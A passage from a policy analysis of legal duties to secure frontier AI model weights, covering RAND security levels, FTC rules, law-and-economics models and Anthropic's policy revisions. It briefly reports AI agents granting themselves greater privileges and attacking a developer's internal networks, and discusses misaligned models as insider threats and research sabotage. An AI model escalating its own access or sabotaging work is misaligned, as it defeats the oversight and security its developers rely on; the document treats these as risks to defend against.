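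Without such devices, SL5 relies on isolation. In the Task Force's design, the developer trains and studies its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights are kept in "enclaves" on that network, each within a single building, and only code that the company has tested and signed can run there. Physical limits on outgoing data are meant to keep the weights inside even if the other defences fail. Larger transfers would have to be made on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites.

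The design suits a company that uses its best model mainly for its own research. The Task Force's primary example is a laboratory approaching fully automated AI research, where the Task Force expects internal use to become more valuable than sales to customers. A copy of the model that serves the public would still need other protection.

Staff are another problem, and the Task Force proposes vetting them at five levels. Only people vetted at the highest level could enter protected areas without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present at all times. The Task Force calls this the closest that a private company can feasibly get to a government security clearance, but is unsure whether it is enough against a state. Developers might need classified contracts, access to government information or new legal powers.

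*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that SL5 requires measures far beyond what private companies can provide. Each extra layer of security costs much more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to the public. The paper proposes remedies including government co-funding, guaranteed purchases and shared infrastructure. This is a good reason to be wary of a law that simply orders companies to reach SL5. Such a law would require them to buy products that do not exist and to vet employees more thoroughly than may be legal or practical, without funding any of it.

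### AI systems as attackers and insiders

RAND classifies attackers on the assumption that skill roughly increases with resources. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI models to increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. If he is right, a criminal group could gain abilities that RAND associated with states in 2024, and a fixed list of controls written to stop criminals would become less effective.

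Deadlines for software updates would probably be among the first requirements to go out of date. RAND's SL2 benchmark allows 21 days to install security updates on the systems that serve customers, and SL3 allows seven days for critical updates. If AI systems can find and exploit a flaw within hours of its disclosure, a company could meet either deadline and still be exposed for most of that time. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws, but the Task Force warns that attackers may craft inputs to fool AI systems that review code. It considers detecting such inputs reliably an unsolved research problem.

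A developer's own models can also pose an insider threat. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents gave themselves greater privileges in software the company hosted and attacked its internal networks more than once. The account comes from OpenAI's technical report. Outside researchers did not examine the incident because it fell outside the period covered by the data they received.

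The Safeguards Rule's login requirement is written for people. An AI agent typically uses access that someone has already granted it, so a second check on that person does little to limit what the agent does afterwards. A rule for weights would have to control what agents can reach and treat their attempts to gain more access as security incidents. The Task Force classes misaligned or compromised AI models as a form of insider threat and expects many of its defences against states to help against them, but its first draft contains no measures designed specifically for such models.

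Another route, distillation, requires no break-in. A company trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, which can transfer some of the stronger model's abilities without copying its weights. RAND counts this among its 38 routes. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the three US agencies accused six China-based AI firms of using distillation on a large scale against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. None of the four duties addresses this, because the answers come from a service the developer offers to the public. RAND's SL3 measures include limiting how many questions one account can ask and monitoring for suspicious patterns across accounts.

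Even if the weights were perfectly protected, a state would have other ways to narrow a technical lead, including stealing research know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 routes to that know-how, and someone can pass on part of it in a short conversation.

### What a useful floor would contain

A legal minimum would still be useful. RAND notes that even the most advanced states rarely mount top-priority operations, and developers face many less capable attackers. Moving from SL1 to SL3 could stop a criminal group or a disgruntled employee from stealing the weights. Basic mistakes help states too, because an intelligence service doesn't need its best tools to steal a forgotten, poorly protected copy.

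A floor raises the cost of an attack for a state, as its supporters sometimes argue, but only up to a point. RAND warns that states reuse the tools they build, so one more operation can cost far less than developing the tools did. A floor could also give false reassurance, especially if a company or a regulator describes compliance as protection against foreign governments. These are reasons to be modest about what the floor achieves, but they do not outweigh its benefits against other attackers.

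The FTC's list would need substantial changes to serve as that floor. Based mainly on RAND's SL3 benchmark, a version for weights would include at least the following:

- Physical security keys for everyone who can affect the weights, and tightly limited permissions for AI agents and other automated programs.
- Encryption with properly managed keys, a small number of known storage locations, and a duty to adopt confidential computing as products meet a published test.
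- Software that prevents staff from reading the weights directly, with approval from at least two people for every full copy.
- Background checks, monitoring of sensitive access, and equivalent security from any supplier whose staff or software could reach the weights.
- Regular tests by a well-funded outside team that receives employee credentials, so that it can test what an insider could do.
- A security chief who can stop a release, and a report to the board before each new top model goes into service.

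A cap on outgoing data is a strong but controversial candidate for the list. In RAND's example, a server can release only 400 kilobytes an hour, so a one-terabyte file would take more than 280 years to copy out. RAND advises assuming that a thief could make do with a tenth of the file or less, but even a tenth would take 28 years. Some of RAND's experts considered caps extremely useful and compatible with normal work. Others thought they were ineffective and would seriously hamper legitimate use. A rule could require a developer to adopt a cap or show that another measure prevents bulk copying equally well.

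The law cannot require products that nobody makes, so protecting weights from states would need a different kind of duty. The law could require developers to start early on the parts that take longest, such as secure buildings and agreements with chip manufacturers. RAND recommends establishing each security level properly before spending on the next, but it makes an exception for organisations that must move up several levels within a few years. It recommends that they begin the slowest work for the higher levels while still completing the lower ones.

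## Should the duty be fixed in advance when there are only a few developers?

A regulator would need time to write a list of minimum controls for model weights and more time to keep it current, and only a handful of companies would have to follow it. Congress could instead require those companies to protect their weights adequately and let an agency or a court judge afterwards whether they had. Economists who study law have worked out when each approach costs less and when each prevents more harm. Much of their theory concerns accidents, so parts of it don't apply well to the theft of model weights.

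### The cost of writing a rule and the cost of using one

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. A rule, such as a speed limit, settles in advance what people must do, while a standard, such as a duty to drive carefully, leaves a court to decide afterwards what it required. Rules typically cost more to create, because someone has to work out the right answer first. Standards cost more to use, because people have to guess what a court would expect and the court then has to decide what the standard required of them. A legislature pays to write a rule once, but the extra cost of a standard recurs each time someone applies it, so rules make more economic sense for situations that come up often.

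Kaplow treats the amount of detail in a law as separate from whether its content is fixed in advance. A rule can be long and complicated and a standard short, so the complaint that rules are too crude to fit everyone applies only to simple rules. A rule for five developers could set different requirements for a company that owns its data centres and a company that rents them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule on protecting weights costs 20 units to write and 1 unit per developer per year to apply, counting the developer's legal work and the regulator's. A standard costs 2 units to write but 5 per developer per year to apply, because lawyers and officials have to argue about what it requires. Over ten years with n developers, the rule costs 20 + 10n and the standard costs 2 + 50n. Even with one developer, the rule costs less, at 30 units against 52.

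That assumes nobody revises the rule for ten years. If the regulator has to rewrite it from scratch every year, the writing alone costs 200, and the rule is cheaper than the standard only with at least five developers.

| Number of companies | Rule never revised | Rule rewritten every year | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 210 | 52 |
| 4 | 60 | 240 | 202 |
| 5 | 70 | 250 | 252 |
| 10 | 120 | 300 | 502 |
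| 5,000 | 50,020 | 50,200 | 250,002 |

With these numbers, each rewrite adds about half a developer to the break-even point, so a rule rewritten every two years needs three developers to break even. The result also depends on the other guesses. If the standard cost 3 per developer per year instead of 5, the rule rewritten every year would need ten developers. If each update cost 5 instead of 20, the same rule would need only two.

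The Safeguards Rule covers far more firms than a rule needs to break even. JD Supra's *FTC's Final Rule Requires Reporting of Data Breaches by Non-Bank Financial Institutions* lists mortgage brokers, motor vehicle dealers and payday lenders among the covered firms, and there must be thousands of them. The FTC's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021) presents the new provisions on access controls, authentication and encryption as guidance for these firms, so each one doesn't have to work out the answer alone. There are far fewer frontier developers. The EU's Code of Practice was drafted with about 5 to 15 providers in mind. In the example, a rule for that many companies roughly breaks even or does better, even if it is rewritten every year.

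These figures cover the cost of running the law but not what it achieves. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to act on the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires. A developer unsure whether a court would expect two people to approve each copy of the weights may require only one. Preventing a single theft could be worth more than the entire cost of drafting the rules, so the number of developers alone cannot settle whether to fix the duty in advance.

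### When the threat of paying for harm is too weak

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares regulation with liability, which makes a company pay for harm after it happens. Liability works best when the company knows more about the risk than the authority does, can pay for all the harm, and expects to be sued. Regulation has the advantage when the harm could exceed the company's assets or victims are unlikely to sue, provided that the regulator knows enough to set a sensible standard. The choice also depends on administrative cost.

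An FTC case differs somewhat from liability in this sense. The agency can act against security that is only likely to cause injury, so it can step in before a victim could sue. But a first violation of Section 5 generally brings no civil penalty, so the company has much less money at stake.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, models how liability and regulation affect a company's spending on care. A company spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The best level of spending for society minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A company facing only liability minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where q is the chance that someone sues and y is the company's assets. If q is less than 1, or y is less than h, the company spends too little. A binding standard avoids that problem, but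 the regulator in the model cannot observe h for each company, so it sets one standard for everyone, based on the average harm.

This example has two developers, A and B, and again uses invented numbers. Theft of A's weights would cause harm worth 49, and theft of the weights of B's more dangerous model would cause harm worth 289. A developer that spends x on security has a 1 in (1 + x) chance of losing its weights, so spending 6 leaves a 1 in 7 chance. Both developers could pay for any harm.

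| Arrangement | A spends | B spends | Total cost, including expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best level for each developer | 6 | 16 | 46 |
| One rule for both, based on average harm | 12 | 12 | 50 |
| Liability alone, with a 1 in 4 chance of paying | 2.5 | 7.5 | 58 |
| A minimum of 6 for both, plus liability with a 1 in 2 chance of paying | 6 | 11 | 48 |

The uniform rule makes A spend twice as much as it should and B too little. It still does better than liability alone when the developer has only a one-in-four chance of paying. In this example, liability would do better only if that chance rose above about 44 percent.

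For a theft by an intelligence service, 44 percent looks very optimistic. Shavell notes that victims may not sue when harm is widely dispersed or hard to trace to its source, and someone hurt by a stolen model might never learn which model it was or whose security had failed. He adds that even a large firm's potential for harm can be great relative to its assets. Developers have commercial reasons to protect their weights whether or not anyone sues, but those reasons cover only the company's own loss.

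The last row of the table illustrates the conclusion Shavell emphasises most, that using regulation and liability together is often best. When liability is enough of a threat, the regulator can set a lower minimum because the more dangerous company will exceed it voluntarily. But with only a 1 in 4 chance of having to pay, B would voluntarily spend just 7.5, so the regulator's best option is to go back to requiring 12 from both companies, and liability adds nothing. For state theft, relying on lawsuits to make up for a low legal minimum would be a mistake unless the law also made thefts much more likely to be discovered.

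Knowledge, the first of Shavell's four factors, is harder to assign to one side for model weights. In an extension of the economic model, part of the harm depends on circumstances only the company knows, and part on something only the regulator knows. This fits frontier AI fairly well. A developer knows where its copies are and what its model can do, while the government may know which foreign services want the weights and how close they are to getting them. If developers underestimate that danger, liability leads them to spend even less on security than they should. A regulator could correct the mistake with a stricter standard or, more simply, by telling the developers what it knows.

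### Reviewing each developer before a theft

In the two-developer example, setting a different level for each company costs the least. Shavell's regulator cannot do this because it does not know enough about each one. A regulator overseeing thousands of firms is in roughly that position, but a regulator overseeing five developers could visit them all.

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission relies on detailed written regulations, but it applies them plant by plant and can add conditions to a plant's licence. It licenses each reactor, examines the site's security plan, specifies the kind of attacker a plant must be able to defeat (the design-basis threat), and stages mock attacks to test the guards. The country has fewer than a hundred power reactors, so inspectors can get to know each site. SAFE-AI, the regime that Mitch and colleagues outline, would similarly have the government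 approve and inspect each developer's plan.

Individual review is expensive. If it costs 20 units per developer per year in the first example, reviewing five developers would cost 1,000 over ten years, four times as much as the rule rewritten every year. Reviewing 5,000 firms over the same period would cost a million and require more inspectors than any agency could hire. Having fewer developers doesn't make each review cheaper, but it keeps the total cost and the number of experts needed manageable.

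The value of individual review depends on how much harm a theft would do. In the example, review costs 15 more per developer per year than the rewritten rule. If a theft would do harm worth 1,000, review covers that extra cost if it cuts the yearly chance of theft by 1.5 percentage points. For a car dealer whose worst breach would do harm worth 10, review would always cost more than the harm it prevented. Nobody has measured how much individual review reduces theft, so the 1.5 points are a target that a regulator would have to meet, not a prediction.

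There is a good economic argument against inspecting everyone. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, points out that a court examines a company's care only if harm occurs, whereas a regulator generally checks whether or not anything has gone wrong. The court therefore has far fewer cases and can examine each one more closely. This saving is large when there are many companies to inspect, as with car dealers, but small when there are only a handful of developers. The argument also depends on the harm becoming known, because a court would have no case to examine if a foreign state secretly copied the weights.

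Advance review could also help the developers. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that court errors create unpredictable risks for companies, which can discourage useful activity, including innovation. They suggest that society may do better to learn beforehand how risky each company is and set safety standards accordingly. In some situations compliance should protect a company from lawsuits altogether, and in others it should only reduce the penalty.

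The argument applies when an activity benefits society more than it benefits the company. Developers would say this is true of frontier AI, and many of their critics would disagree. Even if it is true, full protection from penalties would be a poor policy for model weights, because a developer that found a serious weakness the week after its approval would have little legal reason to fix it. Reducing the penalty only for developers that report such weaknesses would preserve most of the incentive to fix them.

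Opponents of individual review can point to the disadvantages of having so few developers. The regulator would learn most of what it knew from the companies it was judging, and its inspectors might hope to work for them later. Refusing to approve one of five developers would be a major political event, so officials might approve weak plans to avoid it. The regulator would also hold all the approved plans, which would be very useful to a thief. Nuclear plants change slowly, while a developer may reorganise its computing systems several times a year. Licensing every new model would probably be too slow. It would be more practical to approve the systems that hold the weights and review them again only after major changes.

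Supporters can reply that the regulator could apply a written minimum to all developers and use individual review only for defences against states, for which no agreed list exists. This would limit both the room for favours and the number of difficult judgements.

### How thieves differ from accidents

Liability imposed after a theft can still encourage developers to protect their model weights, even though the theft cannot be undone, because the prospect of paying damages gives them a reason to take care beforehand. In Shavell's model, developers who were certain to pay for all the harm would take the right amount of care without any regulation.

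Irreversible losses make it hard to learn by trial and error. Judges define a standard by deciding cases, and each new decision about stolen weights would require another theft or at least a serious lapse. With five developers, there might be one case in a decade. Supporters of case-by-case enforcement can fairly answer that an agency does not have to wait for a theft, as the FTC's 2026 demands to Anthropic and OpenAI suggest, and that other companies can learn from one company's near miss. But this works only if the agency hears about near misses, and a regulator that hears about them regularly is already doing much of what individual review involves.

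In Shavell's model the chance of an accident depends only on how much care the company takes, but a thief can also read the rule and plan around it. If the law requires hardware keys for staff logins, the thief might break in through a supplier whose software connects without one. A published list becomes less useful as attackers adjust to it, so the regulator has to revise it more often, and more developers are needed to justify the work. This is perhaps the best argument for a standard, since "adequate" protection can become stricter without an amendment.

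Defenders of a list can reply that many controls do not rely on secrecy. A thief who knows that two people must approve every copy still has to corrupt both of them. The list would also reveal only the legal minimum, and the developer could keep its other defences confidential. Another argument for a common minimum is that thieves choose their targets. If two companies have similar AI models, a thief will go after the one with weaker security, so one developer's extra spending may send the thief to its competitor. The model leaves out this effect because a careful driver does not push accidents onto other drivers.

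Uncertainty about the law can lead some companies to overspend so that they are well clear of any line a court might draw. Others may spend less because they decide a court could find against them however careful they are. The rulings in Wyndham and LabMD dealt with fairness to the companies, not with whether the uncertainty had made anyone's data safer. Frontier developers can cope with a vague standard better than most companies, since they can afford good lawyers and security experts. But hiring experts may not settle what a court would expect for protection against foreign states, because the experts themselves disagree. A regulator that reviewed a developer's plan beforehand could at least give a single answer, even if it later turned out to be wrong.

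## Who sets the level of security, and what falling short costs

When a regulator enforces a company's security promises, the company decides how much security to promise. The FTC could charge a developer with deception for breaking a published pledge, and California can fine one for ignoring its own plan, but neither can hold a developer to a pledge once the developer has withdrawn it. Developers do revise their pledges, and Anthropic's revisions are the easiest to follow because the company publishes each version of its Responsible Scaling Policy with a log of the changes.

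### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had issued nine versions by July 2026. The early versions made conditional commitments. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic would protect the model to a stricter AI Safety Level (ASL), and would restrict training and deployment if it could not meet that level. ASL-3 required protecting weights from most attackers, including criminal groups, but not from states that targeted the company specifically. ASL-4 would have covered those states too.

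The ASL-3 standard also applied to theft by Anthropic's own employees, with an exception that at first covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, effective May 14, 2025, widened the exception to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. It defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard would therefore cover a receptionist who tried to steal the weights, but not an engineer who works on the servers that run them.

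Anthropic (2026) describes this as a minor revision to a footnote. The changelog gives two reasons. First, the weapons risk at this level comes from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft, and few employees could steal the weights anyway. Second, the main risk from models that automate research is that they sabotage work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

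The second reason is sound but limited. The first leaves out the possibility that a single employee could publish the weights. Anyone with suitable computers could then run the model without safeguards, so the number of possible thieves does not limit the number of eventual users. RAND's own defences against employees begin at SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups.

Anthropic narrowed the standard in the month it first applied it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced the new protections with the release of Claude Opus 4. The timing does not establish a motive, and a narrower promise may not mean weaker security. In October 2024 Anthropic had published plans to require a hardware device, a written justification and a colleague's approval for access to weights, which would all hinder a dishonest engineer. But it called those plans non-binding.

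Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy said that if AI progress sped up enough to fit two years of advances at the 2018–2024 rate into one, the company would need at least ASL-4 security, enough to protect the weights from states. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, has a similar threshold but separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Those plans include ambitious research projects on security and central logs of all critical development work. Protection roughly equal to RAND's SL4 appears only among the recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. It describes the goals in its published safety roadmap as "not hard commitments".

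In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Second, federal politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements, and Anthropic cited RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible". In the policy itself, Anthropic adds that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

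These are serious reasons, though the feasibility argument is stronger for SL5 than for SL4, the level the old commitment roughly corresponded to. Anthropic also said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would undermine the intended spirit of the policy. A developer that faced fines for missing its own targets would be more tempted to set easy ones.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10, 2026 that it had determined it had met the threshold for accelerated AI research. Anthropic based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. According to a document dated the day before, its newest released model probably had not reached the threshold. Under the 2025 policy, a similar finding would have required state-level security for the weights, though the comparison is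 not exact because Anthropic reworded the threshold in April and July. Under the new wording, the company's own plans apply instead, and SL4 is still only a recommendation.

Anthropic also decides whether it has crossed its thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. METR had extensive access to non-public data, and Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the published review.

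A company can also raise its own standard. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic delayed pre-training by at least six weeks, partly to improve the safeguards around its weights. It built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. This is evidence that a company left to itself will not always do the minimum. But Anthropic decided how long the delay would last and what standard would end it, and no outsider could have required either.

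The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to delaying development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own. It must also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can argue convincingly that they have contained catastrophic risk, and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose any changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company. Since April 2025, OpenAI's equivalent policy has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

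### Whether enforcement teaches companies to promise less

One objection to penalising broken promises is that company lawyers will recommend vague promises if only detailed ones can lead to a fine. After the GoDaddy case, a cautious web host might keep the words "award-winning security" and delete its claim to follow a named set of principles. The public would then know less about the company's security, and the regulator would have less to enforce.

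Anthropic's history offers some support for this, even though no regulator was involved. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had completed a round of model evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. Its new policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic explained that the short deadline had led to rushed testing, which may well be right. Still, the company loosened its commitment after narrowly missing it, and a fine would have given it more reason to do so.

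State law may already be having a similar effect. Under version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic will address laws such as California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces criticisms by Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, who calls the company's separate compliance framework weaker than the main policy and says it contains nothing binding on models used internally. Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including supporting SB 53 and delaying a model. Both could be right, since a company can spend heavily on safety and still keep its legally enforceable document short.

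SB 53 took effect less than two months before Anthropic published version 3.0, but the company's stated reasons for the revision do not include fear of liability. The revision also added regular public risk reports. Companies have other reasons to make promises, because customers ask about security and investors read about it. The state laws also require large developers to publish some commitment on weights, though it need not be strong. A legal minimum would limit how far a developer could weaken that commitment, whatever its lawyers advised about the rest of the plan.

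### Who could write a minimum

Congress told the FTC to write the Safeguards Rule. Phillips and Wilson point out that Congress left this power with the FTC when it moved other consumer financial rules to a new agency after the 2008 financial crisis. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act let the FTC use the ordinary procedure for federal rules, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and issues a final version. The 2021 amendments to the rule still took more than two and a half years from proposal to adoption.

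No federal statute gives the FTC a similar instruction for model weights. It could try to write a rule under its general power over unfair and deceptive practices, but the Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975 makes that process much slower. The FTC must publish an advance notice before the proposal itself and notify committees in Congress. It must also offer an informal hearing, where participants may be able to cross-examine witnesses on disputed facts, and publish an analysis of the rule's economic effects. The FTC began this process in August 2022 for a rule on commercial surveillance and data security but had not proposed one by the time its leadership changed in January 2025.

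The Act also requires the FTC to have reason to believe that the practice it wants to regulate is prevalent. That requirement suits ordinary commerce, where thousands of shops may use the same deceptive sales tactic, but it works badly when the aim is to prevent the first serious theft of model weights. With a handful of frontier developers and very few publicly known leaks, the FTC would have little evidence of a widespread pattern, and it would still have to show injury to consumers.

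Courts could also strike down such a rule under the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of vast economic or political significance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to climate regulation in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that agencies would need new legislation before they could require government approval for AI models. They also warn that even an authorised agency might be too slow, because AI changes faster than agencies can make rules.

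A rule requiring five companies to encrypt their weights and limit copying is much less ambitious than requiring government approval for every model, so the FTC could argue that it raises no major question. But many judges would think a consumer-protection agency was stretching an old law if it claimed authority over the defence of AI systems against foreign intelligence services. Free-speech objections should be a smaller problem. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, and a duty to guard a file restricts speech less than a ban on publishing it.

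#### The Commerce Department's export rule

The federal government briefly had a rule on weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which placed export controls on the weights of the most advanced models with unpublished weights. The controls applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the state laws. The department also attached security conditions to some storage of weights abroad.

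Export-control law exempts the department from most ordinary rulemaking procedure, so it could issue the rule quickly and withdraw it just as quickly. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the department announced that it would rescind it and told its staff not to enforce it. The department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries that the rule placed in a second tier.

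Even if the rule had been in force, it would have left a large gap. Export controls govern sending weights abroad or sharing them with certain foreigners, but they generally don't govern how a developer protects weights stored in the United States. The Commerce Department could try again to attach security conditions to export licences, and developers that rent foreign data centres would have to follow them. A general duty to protect weights inside the country would need a different legal basis.

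The government could also act as a customer. Mitch and colleagues say the White House's Office of Management and Budget could create their proposed authorisation programme through policy guidance and federal purchasing rules, without a new statute. The programme would then apply only to developers that want to sell to federal agencies.

Amodei has asked Congress for a law that would require independent testing and let regulators block training or deployment when the risk was unacceptable. Calvin, in criticisms listed by thezvi, says that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law and seems to set a very high bar for federal officials to block a company's development or deployment of AI systems. Legislators considering any such bill would have to compare the new federal duties with the state duties it removed, because a weak federal minimum that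 replaced the state laws could leave weights less protected than they are now.

### The price of a first violation

A minimum security requirement affects a company's decisions more if breaking it is expensive. The table compares the largest civil penalty a developer could face for a first violation of each kind of requirement. It leaves out private lawsuits, which are possible but would depend on someone tracing their injury to the theft of the weights.

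| Source of the duty | What counts as a violation | Maximum penalty for a first violation |
|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | Deceptive claims or unfair security | Generally none; the FTC can seek an order |
| Safeguards Rule | A missing control or an inadequate programme | None under the Rule itself; the FTC can seek an order |
| FTC consent order | Breaking a term of the order | $53,088 per violation at the 2025 rate; each day of a continuing failure can count separately |
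| California's SB 53 | Not following the developer's own framework, among others | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not following the developer's own framework, among others | $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Failing to provide adequate security, among others | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The sources conflict on whether companies face penalties for violating the Safeguards Rule. Phillips and Wilson objected in 2021 that rules with concrete standards "make companies liable for penalties". But the Government Accountability Office had reported in February 2019 that the FTC lacked civil-penalty authority for the data-security provisions of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, and had suggested that Congress provide it.

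The FTC cannot seek civil penalties for a first violation of the Safeguards Rule, as the Government Accountability Office has said. The FTC enforces the Rule with its powers under the FTC Act, which penalises violations only of rules issued under that Act. The Safeguards Rule comes from a different statute, and the FTC could not give itself a new penalty power by amending the Rule. In the 2019 Equifax settlement, for example, the company paid its $100 million federal civil penalty to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which has its own penalty power.

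The dissenters' remark is accurate about the FTC's ordinary trade rules, and a financial firm that breaks a consent order also faces penalties. But the Safeguards Rule carries no fine for a first violation, so their worry that firms would focus on avoiding fines at the expense of managing risk is weaker for that Rule than their wording suggests. A statute for model weights that copied only the Rule's controls and enforcement method would likewise impose detailed duties with no fine for ignoring them the first time.

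In 2021 the Supreme Court made a first violation cheaper still. The FTC had long used Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows injunctions, to make companies give up money they had gained unlawfully. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, which involved a payday-lending business that a lower court had ordered to pay about $1.3 billion, the justices unanimously held that Section 13(b) does not authorise such payments. The FTC can still seek refunds for consumers by other routes, but they are slower and usually require it to prove more.

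AMG Capital matters less for model weights than for payday loans, because refunds return money to customers who lost it. If a foreign state copied a developer's weights, the developer's customers might have lost nothing, so the FTC would have struggled to obtain a large payment over the theft even before the 2021 decision.

Consent orders have more force. A company that failed to meet one requirement for a whole year could owe about $19 million at the 2025 rate, and failures affecting many customers can multiply the total. Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019 to settle charges that it had broken an earlier order. But the FTC can seek these penalties only after an earlier case has put the company under an order, which may be too late to protect a developer's weights.

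### Whether a fine would pay for an upgrade

Suppose a developer with annual turnover of €40 billion is deciding whether to spend €100 million on a legally required upgrade to the security of its weights. It believes that if it skips the upgrade, it has a 10 percent chance of being caught, in which case it expects to pay the maximum fine. Suppose also, for now, that it cares only about money.

If the fine is capped at €1 million, close to the American state limits, a 10 percent chance of punishment makes the expected fine €0.1 million. Skipping the €100 million upgrade therefore saves €99.9 million on average. Better detection would not change the decision, because even certain punishment would cost only €1 million. The state would have to prove about 1,000 separate violations for the expected fine to match the cost of the upgrade.

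With a fine of 3 percent of turnover, the maximum is €1.2 billion and the expected fine is €120 million. The upgrade is now €20 million cheaper than the risk, so the developer buys it. The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

- If the chance of being caught fell below about 8.3 percent, skipping the upgrade would be cheaper.
- If turnover were below about €33 billion, the same would be true at a 10 percent chance.
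- If the regulator imposed only a quarter of the maximum, the expected fine would fall to €30 million.

The third assumption is probably the least realistic, since European regulators have to consider how serious a violation was and how long it lasted, and rarely impose the maximum. An audit that raised the chance of being caught to 50 percent would more than make up for the smaller fines, because the expected fine would then be €150 million even at a quarter of the maximum.

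Real developers also lose money when someone steals their weights. If the upgrade reduced the developer's own expected losses by €80 million, the law would have to supply only the remaining €20 million of incentive. At a 10 percent chance of being caught, a penalty of a quarter of the European maximum would be enough, while the €1 million cap would leave a gap of €19.9 million. Bad publicity, lost customers and a possible order to withdraw the model would add to the incentive under either law.

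The example so far assumes that the law requires the upgrade. Under the state laws, the developer must make the upgrade only if its own plan promises it, so it has a third choice, to amend the plan. California requires it to publish the new version and a justification, but this costs almost nothing, and amending the plan avoids both the €100 million and the fine.

Raising the state cap to 3 percent of turnover would still let developers promise less security, and might make doing so more attractive. The European fine is harder to avoid this way because developers must provide adequate security even if they promise less. A large fine can improve security only when the developer cannot lower the standard it enforces.
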